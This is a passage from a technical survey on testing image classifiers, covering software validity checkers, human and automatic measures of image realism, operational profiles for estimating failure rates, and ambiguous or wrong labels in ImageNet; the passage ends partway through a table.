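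Cost limits how many failures people can check. Weissl and colleagues paid about $2 for a survey of 22 images and one attention check, or roughly nine cents per image. At that rate, two opinions on each of Riccio and Tonella's 1,080 failures would cost about $200, which is cheap for a study. The same check on 100,000 generated failures would cost about $18,000, and developers would have to pay again whenever they retrained the classifier and generated new failures.

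## Software that checks validity

Human checks are expensive, so testers would like to use software instead. A validity checker is a program that predicts whether an image is valid. Researchers score a checker by its accuracy, the share of images on which its prediction matches people's judgment.

A useful checker has to be more accurate than a rule that accepts every image. If 96 of 100 images are valid, that rule is right 96% of the time.

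### Reconstruction error

Both programs in Riccio and Tonella's study, SelfOracle and DAIV, use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The tester trains the VAE on the same images as the classifier, so the VAE reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that an image is out of distribution. The two programs differ mainly in how they decide which errors are too large.

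Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed SelfOracle to warn a self-driving car that it was entering conditions its network might not handle. In a simulator, it predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead. It measures

error = Σ (original pixel value − redrawn pixel value)² / number of pixel values

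SelfOracle sets its threshold using ordinary images alone. It computes the error for each training image and fits a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for quantities that can't be negative. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and SelfOracle sets the threshold so that this fraction of the distribution lies above it. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, which would reject about six of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

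DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation), by Dola and colleagues, uses a decoder that gives a mean and a spread for every pixel instead of a single value. An image's score is its probability under those means and spreads. To set a threshold for the score, DAIV needs a second dataset of images that are the same size as the ordinary ones but definitely show different things. They used the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST for MNIST digits, and CIFAR-10 for SVHN house numbers. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the two datasets.

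On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, the best thresholds scored 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. But a tester needs to separate legible digits from spoiled ones, which is much harder than separating digits from shirts.

### What DAIV rejected

Dola and colleagues used DAIV to check images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, which adapts a method for exploring the paths through ordinary code. The average rejection rate was 42%, but rates varied widely. DAIV rejected every DeepConcolic image. For the four MNIST classifiers, it rejected more than 90% of DeepXplore's occlusion images but less than 1% of its blackout images. It rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of those classifiers and less than 1% for the fourth.

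The rates also depend on the checker. Dola and colleagues repeated the test with PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the probability of each pixel from the pixels before it. It rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST images. But in Riccio and Tonella's study, people accepted all 99 DLFuzz digits on which they agreed. The 42% therefore measures how far the images differ from the training data, and is weak evidence of how many of them people could read.

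The finding that rejected images can inflate coverage is more secure, because it doesn't depend on those images being unreadable. In the earlier example of a small digit classifier, adding 100 rejected DeepXplore images to 100 accepted ones raised neuron coverage from 0.692 to 0.808. Some of that rise may come from using 200 images instead of 100. With DLFuzz, the accepted images activated 24 neurons, and adding the rejected ones activated no more.

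Dola and colleagues compared the two groups on eight networks with four measures of coverage. The rejected images reached at least as much coverage as the accepted ones in 72% of cases. That figure appears to include DeepConcolic, which had no accepted images to compare. Without it, the share in their tables is about 60%. Coverage still can't distinguish familiar images from foreign ones, so designing a generator for high coverage doesn't keep it from producing foreign ones.

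### Comparing the checkers with accepting everything

Riccio and Tonella report that the two checkers matched people's verdicts with an average accuracy of 78%, which they call a good match. The table compares the checkers with the accept-everything rule, using the images on which both judges agreed. Its totals and percentages are calculated from the study's counts for each generator.

| Task | Valid images | Accept everything | DAIV | SelfOracle |
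|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 459 of 478 | 96% | 67% | 83% |
| SVHN | 296 of 366 | 81% | 70% | 76% |
| ImageNet | 64 of 70 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Neither checker beat the rule on any task. On ImageNet, both accepted all 70 images, so they were the rule in practice.

On MNIST, neither program caught any of the 19 invalid images, while DAIV rejected 138 valid digits and SelfOracle rejected 60. Accuracy alone could be unfair to a checker that made such wrong rejections but caught most of the invalid images, which neither program did here. Filtering with DAIV would have made the set slightly worse, since 94% of the images it accepted were valid, compared with 96% of all the images.

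On SVHN, DAIV rejected 40 of the 70 invalid images and SelfOracle rejected 29. But all 29 were black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle also rejected 46 such images that people could read, so it had detected the generator's style rather than invalidity. It caught none of the 40 invalid images from the other four generators.

### Grey digits and patchworks

The errors come from adding up differences pixel by pixel. Every MNIST training image has a black background, so the VAE learns to redraw the background as black. As an invented example, suppose black is 0, white is 1, and a generator brightens 600 background pixels to a dark grey of 0.2. A person can still read the digit easily, but if the VAE redraws those pixels as black, each adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum of squared errors, for a total of 24. If the generator instead leaves the background black and changes the digit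 so that 15 pixels differ from the redrawn image by 1, the total is only 15, although 15 pixels can be enough to make a digit illegible. Any threshold strict enough to reject the illegible digit would also reject the legible one on grey.

In *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Keung and colleagues found the same pattern when four volunteers judged DeepXplore's MNIST images. DAIV accepted only two of 100 occlusion images, although the volunteers accepted 96. It accepted all 100 blackout images, although the volunteers accepted 80. This is probably because blackout adds black specks, which match the background, while occlusion can put brighter pixels where the training images have none.

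ImageNet causes the opposite problem because its photographs are so varied that the VAE learns to redraw nearly any picture, including SINVAD's patchworks of familiar textures. The error formula compares each pixel separately and doesn't measure whether the parts belong together, so an incoherent patchwork can score as well as a real photograph.

Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities' faces as the foreign images in DAIV's second dataset, but the VAE reconstructed many of them about as well as ImageNet photographs. The two sets of scores overlapped, so no threshold separated them well. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to its own training images, a related problem that Dola and colleagues had avoided by choosing MNIST and SVHN.

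### Distance from the training images

A checker can compare features of an image instead of its pixels. DeepSVDD trains a network to turn each image into a list of features, so that ordinary images all lie close to one central point. For an image x with features φ(x) and a centre c, it computes

distance = ‖φ(x) − c‖₂

and rejects the image if the distance exceeds a radius R. In the standard setting, up to 10% of the training images may lie outside that radius, so the checker can reject one ordinary image in ten.

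A single sphere suits data that form a single cluster. If one group of images lies near −10 on some feature and another near 10, the centre is near 0. A sphere large enough to hold both groups also holds the space between them, where there may be no valid images. DeepKNN avoids this by measuring the distance to the image's k-th nearest neighbour in the training data (Zhang and colleagues set k to 50 for MNIST), so valid images can form separate groups.

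Zhang and colleagues compared four validity checkers on MNIST and on photographs taken through a car's windscreen. For the driving images, volunteers judged whether a person could see the road and steer confidently. The first row of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Checker | MNIST | Driving images |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 84% | 75% |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSVDD | 69% | 77% |
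| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 62% |
| DAIV | 51% | 60% |

The distance-based checkers did better than the others, but only DeepSVDD on driving images beat the rule, by about two percentage points. SINVAD's driving images were so blurred that people rejected all 100, yet DeepSVDD and DAIV accepted all of them.

A generator can also use a checker's score to search for images that both fool the classifier and resemble the training data. Dola and colleagues added DAIV's score to DeepXplore's formula and report 5.6 times as many valid images on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. They used DAIV itself to decide which images were valid. Zhang and colleagues tried the idea with eight combinations of generator and task, asked people to judge the images, and found a far smaller gain. The share of valid images rose by 2 to 10 percentage points in four combinations and stayed the same in the other four, three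 of which had already reached 100%.

### Asking a language model

A tester can describe what counts as valid to a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask whether an image fits. Maryam and colleagues, the team behind DeepNaqqal, tested GPT-4o (released in 2024), GPT-5.1 (released in 2025), and LLaVA, an open model. One instruction defined what counted as valid for the dataset, such as a handwritten digit for MNIST, and another asked for a yes-or-no verdict. The prompts included no sample verdicts, since adding them in preliminary trials had made the results worse. The models had repeated the samples' labels whatever the new image showed.

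This approach should suit patchworks because the model can consider what the whole picture shows, but GPT-4o agreed with people on only 48% of SINVAD's ImageNet images and GPT-5.1 on 70%. Accepting every image would probably have produced 77% agreement.

On MNIST, the language models often rejected digits that people could read. GPT-5.1 accepted only 26 of DLFuzz's 99 valid digits, and GPT-4o accepted 46. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple images like these were rare in the models' training data. GPT-5.1 did better on DeepXplore's digits, which include nearly all the invalid MNIST images. It scored 85% there. Accepting every image would have scored 81%, and DAIV scored 11%.

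Both GPT models now have successors, and a different instruction might change the verdicts, so these scores don't show the limit of what language models can do. A tester can check a newer model by running it on images that people have already judged and comparing its results with the rule's.

### Learning from human verdicts

DeepNaqqal learns directly from people's decisions. Maryam and colleagues started with VGG16, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and replaced its last part with one that returns "valid" or "invalid". They trained only the new part, using 70% of the images that people had judged, and kept the other 30% for testing.

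Invalid images were scarce, so DeepNaqqal's training set was expanded with slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of existing ones. Each copy kept its original's verdict. Because DeepNaqqal sorts failures, a copy was used only if the classifier under test still misclassified it.

The table gives each checker's accuracy, averaged over seven runs. The values in the first row are calculated.

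| Checker | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.960 | 0.809 | about 0.95 |
| DeepNaqqal | 0.980 | 0.859 | 0.961 |
| DAIV | 0.677 | 0.701 | 0.947 |
| SelfOracle | 0.834 | 0.759 | 0.939 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.684 |
| LLaVA | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.867 |
| GPT-4o | 0.777 | 0.682 | 0.896 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.782 | 0.752 | 0.922 |

The MNIST and SVHN figures for accepting every image come from Riccio and Tonella's full counts. They should be close to the shares in the test sets because the split preserved the proportion of valid images. The ImageNet figure is a rough estimate because Maryam and colleagues don't give the number of valid images. The estimate uses SINVAD's share of the set, which was a quarter, and the share of SINVAD's images that people rejected, which was probably about 23%. The other generators produced few or no invalid images.

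On MNIST and SVHN, only DeepNaqqal beat the rule of accepting everything. On MNIST, it led SelfOracle by 14.6 percentage points but the rule by only two, or roughly three images per run on a test set of about 143. On SVHN, it scored 0.859 to DeepSVDD's 0.792 and led the rule by five points. (The paper's text gives a lead over DeepSVDD of "up to 0.8%", which doesn't match its table.) A smaller network trained in the same way scored 0.769 on SVHN, below the rule, so DeepNaqqal's lead over the rule there came from starting with VGG16.

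DeepSVDD's score of 0.684 on ImageNet is doubtful. In another of the paper's experiments, it averaged 0.887 over the same four generators. DeepSVDD does not learn from generated images, so its classifications should not have changed between the experiments.

### When the generator is new

A tester with a new generator has no human verdicts on its images. To imitate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on images from every generator except one and tested it on images from the one left out. In another experiment, they trained and tested it on images from the same generator. The table compares the results for SVHN with the calculated score for accepting every image as valid.

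| Generator | Accept everything | Trained on the other generators | Trained on the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus | 0.605 | 0.737 | 0.944 |
| DeepXplore | 0.765 | 0.868 | 0.908 |
| Feature Perturbations | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.801 |
| SINVAD | 0.905 | 0.826 | 0.919 |
| DLFuzz | 0.959 | 0.849 | 0.929 |
| Average | 0.810 | 0.819 | 0.900 |

On a new generator, DeepNaqqal's average lead over the rule almost disappears. The same happens on MNIST, where DeepNaqqal averages 0.960 and the rule 0.959. Maryam and colleagues conclude that DeepNaqqal generalises well to new generators. It does compared with most of the other checkers, but those mostly scored below the rule.

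In this experiment, DeepSVDD's score equals the accept-everything score to three decimal places for every SVHN generator except DeepXplore, so it probably accepted nearly every image from the other four.

Verdicts on the generator's own images help far more. For DeepJanus, accuracy rises from 0.737 to 0.944, with only about 53 training images before the extra copies. The test set had about 23 images, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap to 0.605 is too large for a few images to explain.

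A tester would therefore benefit from having people judge a sample of the new generator's images before choosing a checker. Their judgments show how many of the images are invalid and can be used to train a checker. If nearly all the images are valid, as with DLFuzz, a checker is likely to do more harm than good.

### Sharing the work with people

Software can also decide the easy cases and leave the rest to people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* presents HiL-TV, which compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures. These include the pixel differences, the VAE's reconstruction error and visual information fidelity, the measure that Hu and colleagues used to set limits on altered images. HiL-TV works as follows:

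1. People judge a share of the image pairs, such as 10%.
2. A simple classifier, such as a random forest, learns to predict those verdicts from the 13 measures.
3. It predicts a verdict for each remaining pair, and HiL-TV accepts the prediction if the classifier's confidence is above a set level, such as 95%.
4. People judge a random batch of the pairs still undecided. The classifier then learns from all the accepted verdicts, and the process returns to step 3 until no pairs are left.

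This is a form of active learning, in which a program directs people's effort to the examples it can't settle.

The researchers tested HiL-TV on two datasets. One came from a company that detects defects in power-grid equipment. The company had 847 photographs from South Korea and wanted to know how well its system would work in Canadian weather, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow at three strengths. Two trained labellers rejected images with missing equipment, severe distortion or invented objects. The company's experts then checked whether the defects were still visible, since an image of a cracked insulator must still show the crack after snow is added. Of the 6,493 images in the final set, 54.2% were valid.

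The other dataset had 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images from Hu and colleagues' study. An image counted as valid if people gave it and its original the same label, "car" or "not car", and 80.7% of the images were valid by this standard. Both datasets therefore test partly for label preservation, which DAIV, SelfOracle, DeepSVDD and DeepNaqqal don't check.

The published accuracy counts every human verdict as correct, so it rises as people judge more of the images. The last two columns below are calculated to correct for this. One shows what the accuracy would be if people judged the same share of images, chosen at random, and the tester accepted the rest. The other shows HiL-TV's accuracy on the images that people didn't judge.

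| Dataset | Judged by people | Published accuracy | Same effort, accept the rest | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 19.5% | 96% | 63% | 95% |
| Power grid | 43.0% | 99% | 74% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 97% | 94% |

The power-grid result is the clearest success for any of these checkers. The set contained many invalid images, and HiL-TV judged about 80% of the set with 95% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, people had to judge almost half the images to raise accuracy by six points, and to reach 99% accuracy, the software could judge less than a fifth of them.

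The researchers simulated the human answers with stored verdicts, so the results assume that the person always agrees with the final label. The two power-grid labellers had about three hours of training and still disagreed on roughly 13% of the images, which the researchers removed. In practice, those images would stay in the set, and HiL-TV would probably pass many of them to people.

HiL-TV also needs an original image to compare with each test image. It can check a photograph with added snow against the unaltered photograph. It can check an image that a GAN has produced from a random latent vector only if the tester treats the GAN's starting image as the original and has someone confirm that this starting image is valid.

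## Measuring realism

Validity checkers don't measure how realistic an image is. Realism involves two separate questions: whether the image looks like an unaltered photograph, and whether and how often similar images could reach the classifier in use.

Many images look unaltered but are unlikely to reach the classifier, or look altered but are likely to reach it. A genuine photograph of a school bus lying on its side looks unaltered, but a traffic camera may never take one. A photo-sharing website receives holiday pictures with strong colour filters all the time, even though they look altered. People can judge whether a picture looks altered by examining it, but they can't tell from the picture how often the classifier will receive others like it.

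### A definition that people can test

Researchers have often claimed that people won't notice the changes in unrestricted adversarial examples. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built a standard study to test such claims. Their definition is stricter than Song and colleagues' and begins with an original image that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier returns. Someone then alters the image in a way that no limit on pixel distance describes. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

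1. People most often give the altered image the same label as the original.
2. The classifier gives it a different label.
3. People rate altered images as almost as likely to be real as original ones:

|average rating of altered images − average rating of original images| ≤ Δ

Δ is the largest difference that still counts as negligible.

The starting image must have a single correct label, and the classifier must already return it. Otherwise, an attacker could claim success by leaving a misclassified image unchanged, or by changing the classifier's output from one correct label to another.

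The rating condition compares altered images with the originals rather than with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are old, with low resolution and odd lighting, so an altered picture with the same flaws can still pass. The definition doesn't cover images made from scratch, because they have no original.

### How people rated the images

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on a ResNet-50 network trained to resist small pixel changes, so the attacks had to make larger ones. SemAdv shifts the colours of the whole image, while cAdv and NCF recolour separate regions. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models. They applied each attack to 2,966 ImageNet photographs that showed one listed object, had no visible editing and were easy for the network to classify.

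The study had 346 participants. Each had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs. They then rated 50 original images and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six further images checked that they were paying attention. (In an earlier plan for the study, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), in *How Real Is Real?*, had proposed a slider from −100 to +100.)

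If an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two averages, they may be equal or the study may be too small to tell. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the averages differ by more than a set margin and requires evidence against that assumption.

They set the margin at 0.2 after drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. In the most variable experiment, the average rating of the original images was 0.92, but group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. A difference of 0.2 is therefore about the most that could arise just from asking different people.

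| Attack | Success against the classifier | Altered images | Original images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

(The gaps are calculated from the unrounded ratings.)

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't prove that people saw a difference, but even the smallest gap was more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, designed to fool networks it had no access to, also failed the test, with a gap of 1.01. It fooled a network on only 108 images, or 3.6%.

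AdvPP's changes were the hardest to notice among the six attacks, but they rarely fooled the classifier. NCF nearly always fooled it, with colours that people spotted easily. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success against the classifier doesn't correlate with how hard it is to notice. In their results, though, the more successful attacks tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off, but the results don't rule one out.

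The rating an image receives also depends on the other images participants see. Original images averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. When the alterations were subtle, participants apparently began to doubt the real photographs too. The gap between the ratings of original and altered images is therefore a better measure than the rating of the altered images alone.

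Participants knew they were looking for alterations and had practised finding them, so a guard glancing at a screen might miss changes that they caught. Less visible changes might also be enough to fool an ordinary network. The study is strong evidence that people can detect these alterations when they look closely, but it doesn't measure how often people would notice them in passing.

### A red lizard is still a lizard

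One of the photographs that all six attacks turned into failures shows a green lizard. NCF gave it a prominent, unnatural red colour. People can see the alteration, so the picture isn't realistic in SCOOTER's sense. But it still shows a lizard, so it is a valid input for a classifier that labels animals as "lizard", "dog" or "bird". If that classifier returned "bird", that would be a genuine error.

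The answer is less certain for a classifier with finer labels. ImageNet's label is "green lizard", and its list includes other kinds of lizard, so changing the colour could remove evidence that people need to tell the kinds apart. SCOOTER's ratings can't resolve this because participants judged only whether the pictures were altered and didn't name what was in them.

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked people about the class and the realism of their images. They used StyleGAN to generate pictures of scenes, cars and cats, then changed either the fine details or the broader style until a classifier failed. Three people labelled each of 4,800 such images, and the majority answer matched the intended class 99.2% of the time.

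In a separate experiment, people judged whether images were real or generated. They called 74.3% of the images with changed details real, compared with 70.8% of those with changed style and 74.7% of unattacked StyleGAN images. The attack therefore lowered the share judged real by less than four percentage points, and most of the "generated" judgments were due to the generator itself.

Poursaeed and colleagues say that their adversarial images look indistinguishable from natural ones. Their experiment included 2,400 real photographs, but they don't report what share of them people judged to be real. The claim is reasonable if that share was 75%, but if it was 95%, people could often tell the difference.

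These results show why a study needs to ask about class and realism separately, as Weissl and colleagues did for HyNeA.

### Can software replace the ratings?

Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same rating scale and similar instructions. It rated 96% of the original photographs as real. It gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, but to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP's images was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's average was −0.52.

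Rating 2,966 images with GPT-4o would have cost about $4.90 at 2025 prices, compared with $293 for a human study of one attack, which makes GPT-4o a useful first screen. If it flags most of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too. If it flags few of them, people still need to check the images. Newer models may be better at detecting subtle changes.

The researchers also tested 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original. TOPIQ, a network trained to score image quality, did best overall. Its correlation with people's ratings (0 means no relation) was 0.46 for images from SemAdv, 0.27 for those from DiffAttack, and at most 0.14 for those from the other four attacks.

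Visual information fidelity, the measure behind Hu and colleagues' limits, had the weakest result of all 15 measures for cAdv's recoloured images, at −0.09. Hu and colleagues had not claimed that it suits every kind of change. One likely reason for the poor results is that these formulas measure how much an image has changed. Recolouring a white wall blue changes many pixels, but someone who sees only the blue wall has no reason to think the image was altered.

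### Comparing whole sets of images

Developers of generative models usually measure realism for a whole set of images at once. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network called Inception, trained on ImageNet, converts each image into 2,048 features. FID then compares the features of a set of real images with those of a set of generated ones. The formula, as *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) gives it, is

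FID = ‖μ_x − μ_y‖₂² + Tr(Σ_x + Σ_y − 2(Σ_x Σ_y)^½)

μ_x and μ_y are the average features of the two sets. Σ_x and Σ_y are covariance matrices, tables that record how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal.

With only one feature, the formula becomes

FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the spreads)²

If the feature averages 5 with a spread of 2 in the real images, and 6 with a spread of 3 in the generated ones, the FID is 1² + 1² = 2. A lower score means the sets are more alike, and identical sets score 0.

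Two sets with different distributions can also have an FID of 0. *FLD+* (2024) describes a test that compares a single bell-shaped cloud of points with a mixture of four clouds. The FID is 0 because the mixture has the same overall average and covariance as the single cloud.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), introduced in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), uses the same network but compares images in pairs. A formula called a kernel scores how similar the features of two images are, and then

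KID = average similarity within the real set + average similarity within the generated set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

As a made-up example, if the average similarity is 10 within each set and 9.5 between them, the KID is 10 + 10 − 2 × 9.5 = 1. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) explains that KID, unlike FID, doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve.

KID is also more reliable than FID for small sets. *Demystifying MMD GANs* compares the training and test images of CIFAR-10, whose distributions should be nearly identical. With 10,000 images, FID was still about 8.1 and falling towards zero as the sample grew. KID showed no such bias. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) says that a sound FID usually needs more than 50,000 images.

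Small sets may explain a strange result in SCOOTER. Fazlija and colleagues computed both distances using features from another network, DINOv2. The table lists the attacks by Fréchet distance and gives the number of successful images, calculated from each attack's success rate.

| Attack | Successful images | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Gap in human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | about 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 2.72 |
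| cAdv | about 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | about 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 2.39 |
| ACA | about 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | about 421 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | about 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 1.11 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in almost exactly the opposite order to people. NCF's images, which people found the most obviously altered, have the best score, and AdvPP's have the worst. Fazlija and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on automatic measures. But the Fréchet distance comes out too high for small sets, and NCF has the most images and AdvPP the fewest. The kernel distance puts SemAdv and AdvPP first, which is closer to people's view, although it still ranks NCF's images above ACA's for realism.

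Other researchers have found that FID disagrees with human judgments on larger image sets too. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion-generated faces. According to *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026), the size of FID's bias also depends on which generative model produced the images, so using sets of equal size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

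### Why a set's score can't certify one image

Even a perfect measure of a set would be a poor guide to any one image in it. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real images. A generated set of 1,000 images matches this, except that one image is meaningless and has a value of 5. By the one-feature formula, the set's FID is about 0.00017. In another generated set, all 1,000 images are recognisable but slightly brighter, which raises the feature by 0.1 in each. That set's FID is 0.01, about 60 times worse. A tester who chose the set with the lower FID would get the meaningless image.

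TestifAI, the tool that predicts how combined changes affect a classifier, shows the same problem with real test images. Arif and colleagues used KID to estimate which combinations of blur, contrast and other changes leave images plausible. In one example, they applied two combinations with the same total severity to the same picture. They judged the result likely to be valid for the combination with a KID of 0.043 and probably invalid for the one with a KID of 0.088. For that dataset, scores up to about 0.06 generally seemed acceptable.

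On another dataset, combinations with equal KID scores produced some pictures that people could identify and some that they couldn't. Near the limit of what was recognisable, some pictures from combinations with worse scores were easier to identify than others from combinations with better scores. The score measures a combination's effect on the whole dataset, but the same blur may hide a small object in one picture and leave a large one clear in another.

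TestifAI can also predict the KID of untested combinations from the results for one or two changes. The average error was close to zero for three of its five tasks (one used a text measure instead of KID) but about 0.1 for the other two. An error of 0.1 would make a threshold such as 0.06 useless. These scores can help a tester decide which combinations to inspect first, but someone still has to look at the individual images before counting failures on them.

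### How often the failure will happen

Even if a photograph is valid and looks completely real, developers need to know how often their classifier will receive one like it. An operational profile lists the kinds of input a system will receive and how common each is.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use such a profile to estimate how often a classifier will fail. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate how reliably the classifier labels images in each cell, and weight the results by how often inputs from that cell occur. In simplified form,

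chance of a wrong label per image = Σ (share of images in the cell × error rate in the cell)

The example below applies this to an animal classifier that will label 100,000 photographs from an outdoor camera. All the photographs are clear enough for people to label. (The numbers are invented, and real cells would be much narrower.)

| Kind of photograph | Number | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
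| Clear weather | 90,000 | 1% | 900 |
| Rain | 9,000 | 4% | 360 |
| Light fog | 990 | 20% | 198 |
| Animal upside down | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1.467% | 1,467 |

The classifier is worst at upside-down animals, but fixing that weakness completely would prevent only nine errors, while halving the error rate in clear weather would prevent 450. A test generator that rotates animals could still report thousands of upside-down failures, because it can make as many such images as the tester wants.

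The result also depends on the location. If the developers move the camera to a coast where 30,000 of the photographs are foggy and 60,990 are clear, the expected number of errors rises to about 6,979, and the overall error rate rises from 1.5% to 7.0% even though the classifier is the same.

Error rates have to come from images chosen without regard to the classifier's answers, because a set of selected failures overstates how often the classifier is wrong. Once a generator has exposed a weakness, the tester can measure it on an ordinary sample of the same kind of image.

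It is hard to estimate how common a rare condition is. If the developers examine 10,000 randomly chosen photographs from the camera and find no upside-down animals, the true share could still plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, 100,000 photographs would include 30 upside-down animals and about 27 errors, three times the figure in the table. Zhao and colleagues calculate confidence levels with their estimates, which helps show this uncertainty. However, they demonstrate the method only on simplified cases, and dividing all possible photographs into useful cells is much harder than dividing them by weather.

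Errors also differ in how much harm they do, so nine errors could matter more than 900 if each of the nine caused an accident. Developers can allow for this by multiplying the expected number of errors in each cell by the harm from one error.

### When an attacker picks the image

An operational profile works for accidental failures but not for attacks, because attackers choose what to submit. In the example, an attacker can submit only upside-down animals and get a wrong label for 90% of them, even though such images would otherwise make up only ten of every 100,000 photographs the camera takes.

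If attackers submit 1% of all images, the overall error rate becomes

0.99 × 1.467% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 2.35%

Attacks then cause more than a third of all errors while making up only one image in a hundred.

SCOOTER's test is relevant to attacks that people might notice, such as one in front of guards, but not to a thief unlocking a stolen phone in private.

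## When the correct label is in doubt

A photograph can be clear, realistic and typical of what a classifier receives and still have no single correct label. If a tester accepts only one label for it, some of the recorded failures will be correct answers.

An image may show objects from several classes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph labelled "hammer" that also shows a screwdriver and a power drill, which are both ImageNet classes. Class names may also overlap, as "sunglass" does with "sunglasses" and "laptop" with "notebook" in ImageNet. Sometimes the dataset label is wrong, as when a feather boa is labelled "quill" in ImageNet. An image may also fall between two classes. The title of *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) refers to a photograph of unbaked bagels that is labelled "dough"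 in ImageNet and that a network labelled "bagel".

### Allowing more than one label

ImageNet's builders searched the internet for pictures of each class, then asked people whether that class was present. People who are asked about only one label at a time can miss a better one. For example, "passenger car" may seem acceptable for a picture of a school bus until they see "school bus" on the list.

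Beyer and colleagues therefore relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most researchers use as a test set:

1. A varied group of networks proposed labels for each image. The researchers started with 19 networks and kept six, whose proposals covered 97.1% of the labels that five experts had accepted for 256 sample images.
2. If the networks all agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. That left 24,889 images to check.
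3. Five crowd workers saw each image with up to eight proposed labels. For each label, they answered "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise.
4. A statistical method estimated how often each worker made mistakes, and used this to decide which labels to keep. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth opinion, because telling species apart often takes an expert.

This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers discarded the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left. They counted a classifier's output as correct if it matched any of the image's new labels. By this measure, the original ImageNet labels scored 90.02% and the two best networks scored about 90.5%, so the networks were about as reliable as the labels that researchers had been using to grade them.

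Networks can also score higher against the original labels by learning the dataset's labeling biases. A picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label on 29.9% of the "desktop computer" images. Two networks matched it on 71.1%, so they had apparently learned which object ImageNet's label usually refers to in such images.

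The new labels have a gap of their own, because step 2 keeps any wrong label that all the networks repeat.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known datasets for wrong labels. Using a method called confident learning, their software estimates how many labels are wrong and flags that many images, starting with those that have the most negative gap (the given label's score minus the highest other score). Test generators use the same measure to search for failures. A strongly negative gap can mean either that the classifier is badly wrong or that the label is wrong.

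To find out which, the researchers showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. The workers could choose the given label, the label the software suggested, both or neither. The researchers rejected the given label if fewer than three workers chose it.

| Dataset | Images | Flagged | Label rejected | Suggested label chosen | Both | Neither | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
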